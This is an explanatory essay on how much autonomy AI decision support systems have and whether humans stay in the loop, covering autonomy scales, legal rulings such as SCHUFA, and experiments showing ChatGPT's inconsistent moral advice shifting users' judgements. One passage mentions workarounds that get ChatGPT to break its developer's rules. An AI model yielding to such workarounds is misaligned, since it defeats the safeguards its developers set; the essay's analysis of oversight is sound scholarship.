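# Autonomy of intelligent decision support systems and the risk that humans are left out of the loop

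## Decision support systems and the worry about their autonomy

A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision. It may collect the relevant data, calculate the consequences of each option or recommend one, but the person makes the choice. The idea goes back to research on how organisations make decisions, much of it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and decision support became a research field of its own in the 1970s. In 1987 Texas Instruments finished a system for United Airlines that helped staff assign aircraft to gates, first at Chicago O'Hare and at Stapleton in Denver.

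An intelligent decision support system uses AI techniques to inform or advise the person who makes a decision. Some ethicists worry that such systems could become so autonomous that people no longer take part in the decision or have any control over how the system reaches it. How seriously to take this worry depends on what "autonomous" means for a system that gives advice, and on what the people who raise the worry have shown.

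### From expert systems to chatbots

The oldest kind is the rule-based expert system. Its developers ask specialists what they know and write the answers as if-then rules. For example, a pharmacy program warns when a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes, because somebody entered that pair of drugs in a list. Such systems can match human experts where the relevant factors are well known, but they do badly on cases nobody foresaw.

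Other systems learn from data. To predict which applicants will repay a loan, a bank can give an algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm adjusts numerical weights until its predictions fit those records. The loan officer then sees a score next to each new application. People at the bank still choose the records, the outcome to predict and the score below which an application counts as risky.

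The newest kind of decision support system is the large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and the basis of ChatGPT. It isn't limited to a set subject, so someone who wonders whether to report a colleague's mistake can type the question and get a recommendation in fluent prose, with reasons. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT for moral advice two weeks after its release and got conflicting advice on the same dilemma.

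*The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, a literature review by Poszler and Lange (2024), summarizes the worry about autonomy. It counts expert systems among the traditional approaches and dates intelligent systems to the twenty-first century. That division is a little too sharp, since expert systems came out of the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s and the term "intelligent decision support system" is nearly as old. The review's examples of the newer systems vary widely and include automated weapons that help soldiers determine whether to hit a target, clinical software that helps doctors distribute scarce resources, and "artificial moral advisors" for personal matters.

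Poszler and Lange's distinction between two ways of guiding a user is more useful for the question of autonomy. In process-oriented navigation, the system supplies information or questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. Their example is SocrAI, a proposed assistant that would question people in the manner of Socrates. In outcome-oriented navigation, the system starts from fixed principles, chosen by either the users or the programmers, and steers towards a particular result. A hospital tool that ranks patients by the principle "sickest first" works this way. Poszler and Lange add that outcome-oriented systems sometimes carry out the decision as well, so the category includes systems that do more than advise.

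### Machine autonomy and human autonomy

Poszler and Lange define a system's autonomy as the capability to conduct "autonomous decisions and action without direct human instruction and interference", a definition they borrow from a 2019 article by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on robots and moral skill. The definition is partly circular because it contains the word "autonomous". Without that word, it describes a system's capacity to decide and act without direct human instruction or interference.

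The word "direct" makes the definition too broad. The pharmacy program issues its warning without anyone telling it to at that moment, so it technically has some machine autonomy, even though people wrote every rule in it. Many other systems that worry nobody also meet the definition. The word "action" causes the opposite problem by making the definition too narrow. Wong writes about robots and other smart machines, and robots act on the world, but an advisory system's only action is to present a recommendation to someone.

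Human autonomy, a person's capacity to decide by their own reasons and values, differs from a system's autonomy. Poszler and Lange use the same noun for both. In their review, "autonomy" is a property of the system, while "autonomy enhancement" is a benefit to the user, who reaches a decision that fits their own ethical principles. In *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users’ Digital Well-Being*, Shin (2025) coded 240 publications and sorted their ideas of human autonomy under two labels, "autonomy as supported through technology" and "autonomy from human control". Out of context, the second label could mean freedom from control by people or nearly the opposite, the autonomy that a person has through being in control.

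Machine autonomy and human autonomy can change independently. If a bank orders its loan officers to refuse every applicant below a certain score, the officers have almost no room to decide by their own reasons, even though the software only prints a number. A spam filter sorts mail without instruction but does not interfere with its owner's serious decisions. Evidence that systems have become more autonomous is therefore not enough to show that people have lost autonomy.

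### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" probably comes from control theory, where a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes three positions a person can have in relation to this loop. A human in the loop must act in every cycle before the decision takes effect. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when needed, like a factory worker who watches several assembly robots and interrupts when one fails. A human out of the loop takes no part. The paper's example is a driver-assistance system that detects a coming collision and overrides the driver, who could not react in time.

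As that example shows, a design can sensibly aim to take people out of the loop. Discussions of the loop tend to conflate controlling a system with configuring it. Controlling a system means stopping, correcting or overriding it while it runs or before its output takes effect, whereas configuring it means setting in advance how it calculates, by choosing its rules, weights, thresholds, instructions or training. The driver cannot control the emergency braking during the half-second in which it happens, but the manufacturer's engineers have configured it and can configure it differently in the next version.

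Methnani and colleagues similarly write that humans can still oversee a system from outside the loop, as long as its behaviour is explicit and known. They do not think this holds for every AI system. When many software agents interact, for instance, the group can behave in ways that its designer did not expect and cannot influence. As a remedy, they propose what is known in European guidelines as "human-in-command", in which people set the conditions for a system's operation and use, and decide how to evaluate it.

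A person in the loop may still lack control, either because they have too little information to judge what the system proposes or because they have a say over one component but not over the others that matter. Methnani and colleagues therefore reject the idea that human presence alone satisfies the demand for oversight, which policy guidelines make to protect human autonomy.

When a decision support system only advises, there is a human in the loop by definition, because the advice changes nothing until a person acts on it. The claim that humans have dropped out of the loop can then mean either that the system has been given the power to carry out its own recommendations, or that the person is still there but no longer contributes anything. Each would take different evidence to show.

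### The review and its passage on autonomy

Poszler and Lange reviewed research on how intelligent decision support systems help or hinder people's ethical decisions. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore for English-language publications up to the end of 2023 and found 1,211 records after removing duplicates. Screening reduced these to 34, and following citations backwards and forwards added 11, for a total of 45 publications. They included work on systems that assist human decisions and on systems that fully automate them, so "the system" in the review can refer to either.

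The two authors read all 45 texts and coded them from the bottom up, labelling what each text contained, grouping the labels into themes and grouping the themes into broader dimensions. One dimension covers the sources of a system's influence on its users. Some of this influence comes from the people who build the system, through their errors, biases and preferences. The rest comes from the system itself, for which the review lists seven properties: autonomy, efficiency, reliability, value neutrality, flexibility, immersiveness and complexity or opaqueness. The review includes these properties because the literature mentions them, and its method does not test whether any real system has them, or to what degree.

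The three sentences on autonomy combine four publications with four different subjects, though a quick reader could take them to describe a single observed trend with a recent example at the end. The first sentence is Wong's definition. The second is the claim that a system's autonomy can increase until humans are entirely "out of the loop" and can no longer control and configure its calculations and operation. The third is the claim that workarounds exist that get ChatGPT to break its rules.

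The phrase "out of the loop" comes from *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz's (2023) moral critique of lethal autonomous weapons. They write that such weapons either reduce the human to a supervisor or remove the human entirely. These are two ways of building and using a weapon, and Renic and Schwarz do not claim that an advisory system drifts from one to the other as it improves. In their account, humans leave the loop because military planners want speed. They quote an American general who asked in 2021 whether a person could pick out the robots in a swarm one by one, and whether a human in the loop was necessary.

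For the loss of control and configuration, Poszler and Lange cite van de Voort, Pieters and Consoli, who proposed a classification of how computers take part in moral decisions in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Poszler and Lange use "so that" to present being unable to configure a system as a result of being out of the loop, linking a paper about weapons to this paper about classification. The emergency brake shows that the one does not necessarily follow from the other.

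The sentence on workarounds comes from the discussion section of Krügel and colleagues' paper. Their experiment tested whether ChatGPT's advice shifts people's moral judgement, and they tried no workaround in it. The journal received the review in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, and a revised version in February 2024, so the example must have been added after the first submission.

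Poszler and Lange signal that they are reporting claims here, not findings, by opening the sentence on growing autonomy with "It is assumed" and the one on workarounds with "It is argued". The passive wording leaves it unclear whether the cited authors, the reviewers or the field at large hold these views. Poszler and Lange are more critical elsewhere on the same list. Under reliability, they set the claim that artificial moral advisors judge consistently against studies that found the opposite, and they also report disagreement about value neutrality and flexibility. Under autonomy, they give no opposing view and no measurements, such as a comparison of systems over time or a count of how often a person still intervened.

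The worry may still be justified, but its parts need to be examined separately. The first is whether advice in effect becomes the decision. If a doctor or a loan officer follows every recommendation, the system may determine the outcome as surely as an automatic one would. Whether people do follow advice this consistently is a question about behaviour and cannot be settled by defining autonomy. The second is whether the people who are supposed to check a system's output continue to do so, because if they stop, they are only nominally in the loop.

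It is also unclear who can still set the calculation, because "humans" in the passage could mean the developer who builds the model, the deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) or the user who receives the advice. A user who cannot change a single weight is in a very different position from a developer who cannot. A more basic doubt is whether the workarounds show autonomy, since users type them to get something the developer has tried to rule out. A system that complies bypasses its developer's rules by following another person's instructions, and it is far from obvious that this counts as autonomy.

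## Degrees of autonomy in a system that gives advice

To claim that a system's autonomy can grow until people are out of the loop, we need a way to compare degrees of autonomy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including vehicles that do part of the work by themselves. It includes a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

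### Ten levels and four stages

In the usual wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it lists every option, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 the person has no part in the process.

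A system that only advises belongs at levels 2 to 4. Better advice doesn't raise its level, since a program that recommends the right drug every time is still at level 4. It can reach level 5 only if somebody connects it to the hospital's ordering software and gives it permission to place orders. On this scale, the growth in autonomy that Poszler and Lange report as an assumption would result from decisions by developers and deployers.

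A single number for a whole job leaves out a lot. Level 4 describes how the computer takes part in the choice, but not who collected the facts or worked out what they mean. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

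A hospital alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, can, for example, work in four stages. First, the software gathers information by copying each patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the hospital's records every few minutes. Second, it analyses them by calculating a risk score for each patient and sorting the ward list by score. Third, it selects a decision and recommends an antibiotic for the patients at the top. Fourth, it sends the order to the pharmacy.

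The hospital can stop automating after any of these stages. It can also automate a late stage and leave the early ones to people, as it does when a doctor makes the diagnosis, chooses the drug and sets a pump that delivers the dose overnight. More automation doesn't have to reduce human control. A doctor who gets all the laboratory results automatically has more information to base a decision on than one who has to look for them.

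Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge each choice mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with the system, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Their reason is that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. In the sepsis example, a doctor who used to walk round the ward looking for sick patients now reads a list and decides whether to believe it.

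The early stages can matter more than their place in the model suggests. Suppose the ward has thirty patients and the doctor can see ten of them before noon. If the doctor goes down the list from the top, the software's ranking determines which twenty patients wait, even though the software hasn't recommended any treatment. The alert threshold has a similar effect. A doctor who checks every alert carefully may still never look at the patients for whom the software raised none, and would then be in the loop only for the cases it flags.

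### Whose criteria the advice follows

The stages describe how much of the work a system does, but not whose standards it follows. Poszler and Lange's review is more helpful on that question. It separates systems that guide the user's own reasoning from systems that steer towards an outcome, and it sorts the features of both into three groups. Informational features supply facts without suggesting what to do, analytical features comment on the user's decision, and suggestive features recommend one.

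A process-oriented system relies on informational and analytical features. It might alert a soldier that civilians are present, prompt the user to justify a choice, or point out a logical fallacy in the justification. One system in the literature would prompt the user with the question "Would you like to see your decision reported in the newspaper?" The only suggestions Poszler and Lange found for this type concern how to carry out a decision the user has already made. Outcome-oriented systems recommend the decision itself or check the user's decision against fixed principles.

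Of the four stages, a process-oriented system mostly stops after analysis, whereas an outcome-oriented one continues to selection. The boundary is not firm, because Poszler and Lange count predictions among the process-oriented features, including medical diagnoses in life-or-death situations. A program that gives a patient a 3 per cent chance of surviving an operation makes no recommendation, but few surgeons would feel that the decision was still open.

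Poszler and Lange further divide outcome-oriented systems by who sets the criteria. In a participatory system, users set them. They might enter their moral values, and the system would then mark the option that fits these values best, or warn them when they are about to act against one. In a heteronomous system, the programmers choose the criteria. They might build in a general theory such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, or a professional norm, such as courage in the military.

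This division leaves out the deployer. If a hospital's management tells its supplier to rank patients by "sickest first", the management has chosen the principle, not the programmers or the doctors who read the ranking. The effect on the doctors is the same as in a heteronomous system, but a doctor who objects can raise it with the hospital's management, which is easier than persuading a software company.

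Participatory systems seem to preserve more human autonomy, since the user decides by their own values. But as Poszler and Lange mention elsewhere in their review, users' biases enter the system along with their values. A user may also enter a principle they accept in the abstract but find repellent in a particular case, and a system that applies the principle faithfully won't detect the conflict.

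In both subtypes a person has chosen the criteria, and the review describes no subtype in which a system chooses its own. A participatory system could reach level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, carrying out every decision without asking, and still follow the principles its user entered. Like the emergency brake, it would run outside anyone's control, even though a person had configured it.

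Poszler and Lange cite a paper by van de Voort, Pieters and Consoli for the loss of control and configuration, but the paper does not obviously show such a loss. It classifies the relations that a computer can have with an individual whom its work affects and with a third party that programmed the computer, controls it or receives information from it. Van de Voort, Pieters and Consoli define a computer as a system that calculates its output by following a predefined script. They also require the system to be intelligent, aware of its surroundings and autonomous, meaning that it can run without constant human input. A system that follows a script somebody wrote can therefore still be autonomous in their sense.

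Their classification has four relations. In observation, the computer collects information about the individual, as a surveillance camera does. In interference, it pursues a goal by acting on the individual, with an armed drone as the extreme case. In interaction, it deals with the individual directly, like a care robot that watches over a patient and helps them out of bed. In advice, it makes a recommendation to the third party, who then observes or interferes with the individual in its place. The sepsis alert observes the patient and advises the doctor. If the hospital lets it order drugs by itself, it also interferes with the patient.

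The relations overlap, since interaction and advice both combine observation and interference. They also fit badly when someone asks a chatbot about their own illness, because the person who gets the advice is also the person it affects. But the classification includes the affected individual, whom most scales of autonomy leave out. For example, a loan officer who overrules the software whenever it seems wrong may feel fully in control, but the applicant can't overrule the decision, whether the officer or the software makes it.

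Van de Voort, Pieters and Consoli argue that machines now make their own decisions and shape morality by doing so. That claim is about what kind of thing these machines are, not evidence that advisory systems turn into interfering ones over time. The classification also doesn't describe a progression from one relation to the next.

### Scales for agents

The question of how much autonomy a system has came up again with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user.

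"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates its five levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the model and its tools the same throughout. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and answers questions but can't edit the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and shut the agent off with an emergency switch.

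Because the same model can work at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

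Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits this definition less well. Testers would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, and if its success rate reached a chosen threshold, the agent would count as level 5. Otherwise they would repeat the test with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reached the threshold. This measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much it gets. A poor agent would get a low level of autonomy even if a company left it to run unsupervised.

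Such scales can use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and measures for agents, compares Feng and colleagues' roles with the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both scales include a "consultant", but for Morris and colleagues it is the AI, which waits until a person calls on it, and for Feng and colleagues it is the user. Morris and colleagues also tie higher autonomy to progress in general capability, a link that Feng and colleagues want to loosen. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at Morris and colleagues' level 1, so a low level of autonomy does not guarantee that the user is thinking independently.

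Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply the five user roles to decision support. Their scheme helps organisations decide how strictly to govern the AI systems they have built. They place a typical decision support system at level 1 or 2 and give it the lowest autonomy score, because they regard human control of the final decision as a "defining property" of such systems.

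The scheme scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest of three risk tiers. Decision support averages only 1.42, but it is placed in the highest tier because clinical and financial systems often work with regulated data, which scores a 3 for data sensitivity. If the data were less sensitive, the same system would drop to the middle tier, even if its users depended on it heavily.

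The reasoning about autonomy is weak because it uses a definition to settle whether the person who signs has also made a judgement, which only observation could establish.

Even judged by design alone, a rating of level 1 or 2 is often too low. The sepsis alert runs all day without anyone requesting it, and its more advanced form shows the doctor one finished order to sign, which makes the doctor an approver (level 4). Feng and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. Their level 3 agent may ask what kind of report the user wants, while their level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. They worry that approvers will come to approve without proper review.

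Some of Liu and colleagues' other scores have the same problem. They rate decision support as fully reversible, presumably because a user can ignore a recommendation, but an operation that a surgeon performs based on one can't be undone. They also give agents that make purchases and payments the score for "read-only or advisory" authority, which contradicts their description of those agents. They call the scores illustrative, and it would be unwise to treat them as more than that.

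### A formal account of the person in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses degrees of autonomy using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot calculate. Computability theory has long used oracle machines, which are programs that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. In the paper, the person is the oracle. The result may depend on both the program, *T*, and the function *f* that turns its questions into the person's answers.

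What matters is how much *f* can change. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a real query if the computation can branch at that point and the branches don't all lead to the same possible outputs. A question whose answer the program ignores is not a real query. Nor is one where the person can only let the program continue or stop it. They then distinguish three set-ups by the number of real queries:

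- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The program computes the same result for everybody, and the person can at most prevent it from finishing.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the very end. The program turns the input *x* into a question *q*(*x*), and the person's answer, *f*(*q*(*x*)), is the result.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, possibly without any limit fixed in advance, and each answer can affect what the program asks next.

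Their example is a route planner. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, this is trivial monitoring. If it shows several routes to choose from, this is endpoint action. If it first asks where and when the driver wants to travel, then how many stops are acceptable, and works out the route as the driver answers, this is involved interaction. A single choice at the end could in principle replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but the driver would have to pick from 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) routes.

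An advisory system's degree of autonomy depends heavily on what happens after a user refuses its advice. A doctor who can only accept or reject the software's order is a trivial monitor. If the doctor can reject it and write a different order, the final decision is a real query and the set-up is endpoint action. The table shows where five versions of the sepsis alert's treatment advice would fall on the three scales.

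| What the alert does | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a few suitable treatments | Level 3 | Operator | Endpoint action |
| Recommends one, and the doctor writes the order | Level 4 | Operator | Endpoint action |
| Prepares an order that the doctor can only approve or reject | Level 5 | Approver | Trivial monitoring |
| Sends the order unless the doctor cancels within ten minutes | Level 6 | Between approver and observer | Trivial monitoring |
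| Sends the order and informs the doctor | Level 7 | Observer | No person in the loop |

The second and third rows might differ by one button on the doctor's screen, but in the formal account the doctor goes from choosing the treatment to being able to veto it.

The formal account does not cover habit, because whether a query is real depends on how the program could branch, not on how the person actually answers. A doctor who always picks the first treatment on the list produces the same results as a program with no doctor, but the set-up still counts as endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues therefore also list ways human oversight fails, and trace these failures to the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

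Chiodo and colleagues use the list to analyse the collision in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying them, and it warned the human operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly the time a person needs to react. The car had required no action from the operator for nineteen minutes, and the operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone. They class this as trivial monitoring. That is slightly too strict, since an operator who takes the wheel can steer as well as stop, but with so little warning this made no practical difference.

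Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, partly because it makes a system easier to explain. A program that consults a human only at the end is one large black box. Each real query before then reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, which divides the large box into a chain of smaller ones. But involved interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a doctor and a program have exchanged twenty questions and answers before a patient gets the wrong drug, it may be impossible to tell which contribution led to the error. With endpoint action, a court at least knows who made the last choice. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

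"Unavoidable" may be too strong, because the mathematics defines the three set-ups but not explainability or responsibility. The trade-off rests on an ordinary argument about how courts and investigators find causes. A complete log would reduce the trade-off but not remove it. Because the programs in this theory are deterministic, an investigator could use the log to run the case again with one of the doctor's answers changed. This would work up to the program's next question. If the changed answer leads to a question that the doctor never saw, nobody knows how the doctor would have replied. The log therefore helps less when more questions follow the changed answer.

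The clear responsibility in simpler set-ups is also of doubtful value. After the Uber collision, criminal and civil liability fell on the operator rather than the company, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company's safety culture poor. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the person a scapegoat in this way. Responsibility is easy to assign in such a case mainly because only one person was in the car, regardless of how much that person could have done to change the outcome.

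### Where law separates advice from decision

Autonomy is a matter of degree, but courts and regulators have to decide whether a rule applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented to it. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still put their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

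European guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful. This closes the most obvious loophole in the word "solely", which otherwise seems to exempt every advisory system because a person always comes between the advice and the decision. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, endpoint action generally meets this standard but trivial monitoring doesn't. They consider the standard too low, since someone who sees only the finished output of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether it has infringed anyone's rights. They make the same criticism of the oversight the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

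In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely informed its customers, who made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

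The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation if it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score without knowing how it was calculated. The Court answered a question of interpretation and left the German court to decide the dispute.

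Chiodo and colleagues read the ruling as a case of endpoint action that reverted to trivial monitoring, and suggest that SCHUFA could have prevented this with a more interactive set-up. That would be hard to arrange, since the people who would have to answer the system's questions work for the bank, not SCHUFA. Under the ruling, the same score from the same software can count as advice if a bank weighs it against other evidence, but as a decision if the bank nearly always follows it. A scale based only on a system's design could not distinguish these two cases.

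By contrast, the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from certain devices. It must also let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies these conditions, revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but guidance cannot change the statute, so the requirement for independent review remains.

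A pharmacy program that warns of a clash between two drugs can easily meet this condition by naming the drugs and citing the study that found the problem. The condition is harder to meet for a sepsis score that a neural network has calculated from hundreds of measurements. The developer can list the measurements, but a doctor can't work out from the list why one patient scored higher than another. Software that doesn't meet the condition loses this exemption, and the FDA can regulate it as a device, though the law doesn't treat it as a decision-maker for that reason.

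The FDA's test is more practical than the SCHUFA ruling because a developer can try to meet it before selling anything, whereas a credit agency can't know how strongly a future customer will draw on its scores. But the test concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A program could explain its reasons in full while doctors at a hospital sign its recommendations every time without reading them. It would meet the FDA's test, but under the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA it might well count as having made the decision.

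## How advice comes to decide the outcome

SCHUFA's software cannot refuse anyone a loan, but according to the German court, a low score almost always led to a refusal. This can happen without an order to follow the score, as long as following it is easier and less risky for a bank's staff than going against it.

### Why agreeing is easier

Suppose a loan officer sees a "high risk" rating on an application before she reads the file. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The officer reads the file with the rating in mind, and most files contain something that could explain it, such as a recent change of job. Without the rating, she might have passed over the same detail.

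People sometimes give advice too little weight. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, describe earlier research in which people revised an estimate after taking advice but stayed too close to their own first figure. An officer who sees the score before making her own estimate has no first figure to stay close to.

Forming a view before receiving advice only partly protects people from deferring to it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random.

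The officer could also check the score, for example by phoning the applicant's employer and asking for newer bank statements, but that would take half an hour, while accepting the score takes a click. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. This is a problem because output is often hardest to verify when the system has combined more data than a person could, and that ability is a large part of the reason for buying the system.

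The bank can add to the pressure unintentionally. If it asks for a written reason only when an officer overrules the score, each disagreement makes extra work for her. She is also easier to blame if the applicant later defaults, because she can defend the decision only by her own judgement and not by the score. This pressure affects even officers who think the software is poor, so a survey of how much staff trust it would not reveal the problem.

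Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. A high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove automation bias, because one officer may accept a score she knows is wrong for fear of blame, and another may agree because she has checked the file and found the score right.

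### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's 2023 experiment tested advice that could not have been reliable. On 14 December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT several versions of the question of whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

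A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging the dilemma, each participant read one of the six answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three wordings.

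In the bridge dilemma, 63 per cent of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it and 25 per cent when ChatGPT advised against it. When participants were told that the advice came from a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. The advice reversed the majority view, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. The advice also shifted judgements in the switch dilemma.

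These results come from the 767 participants (41 per cent) who could afterwards name both their adviser and the advice. The researchers had announced in advance that they would exclude everyone else, which makes sense if the aim is to study people who absorbed the advice. But someone who skims a chatbot's answer is probably influenced less, so the effect on ordinary users may be smaller.

Afterwards, 80 per cent of the participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This does not prove that they were deceiving themselves. In the bridge dilemma, ChatGPT's two recommendations produced results 38 percentage points apart. If people's unadvised view lay somewhere between those results, an average of 19 per cent of each group would have had to change their minds to produce the gap. That is close to the 20 per cent who, across the whole experiment, admitted they had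 changed theirs.

The stronger evidence comes from what participants said they would have thought without advice. The recommendations were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with similar views. Yet the views they said they would have held without advice still differed according to the advice they had read, by about as much as their actual judgements did in most conditions. Some participants had apparently adopted ChatGPT's position and believed it was their own. Participants were more willing to suspect that the advice had influenced others, since only 67 per cent thought that other participants would have judged the same without it.

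The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the recommendation to push or the recommendation not to push had more effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a study in Japan that included such a group. Of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5 per cent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 per cent of pushing the stranger. Ikeda gave 1,814 other people advice on one of four decisions, either from ChatGPT or from a supposed expert. The advice shifted judgements in the switch dilemma but had no significant effect in the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found a strong effect.

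Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotions are harder to influence, which would explain the Japanese result but not the American one. The two experiments also used different texts and different rules for selecting participants. Until someone explains the conflict, the 38-point shift is best treated as a result from one sample and a poor guide to how far chatbots move people in general. Ikeda's participants were also influenced in a choice between two surgeons and in some choices about money. Those who generally found decisions difficult were influenced more, but their trust in AI made no difference.

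ChatGPT's persuasiveness does not seem to explain the American result. In May 2023 Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people and deleted ChatGPT's argument from half of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. With the argument, 70 per cent approved of pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 27 per cent when it advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, which did not differ statistically significantly from those with it. Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they didn't follow it more often.

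The researchers conclude that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and find reasons for it afterwards. This fits the data, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt relieved. Participants in a paid five-minute survey may also have taken the transcript as a hint about the expected answer. The example is also out of date, since the paper notes that ChatGPT now recognises the trolley problem and recommends neither option. Everyday dilemmas are harder for a chatbot to recognise.

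### Is the human in the loop a placebo?

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports earlier experiments by the same team on whether people notice when an adviser deserves no trust. The team analysed the answers of 1,593 people who had to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who found the stranger better qualified for a job, some a prosecutor who had to pick which of two suspicious firms to raid, and some a health official with one place to give on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them whether it was ethically acceptable to favour the friend.

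The researchers varied what participants knew about the adviser. The table shows the share who favoured the friend, counting everyone whose answer on a 0-to-100 scale leaned that way.

| Adviser | Advice: unacceptable | Advice: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
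| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

Participants ignored the convicted criminal's advice but not the advice of the algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. This comparison is slightly weakened because the researchers ran the algorithm's conditions first and the criminal's afterwards, so they did not randomly assign participants between the two. The criminal's group also contained more men. The result held after controlling for sex, age and several attitudes, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

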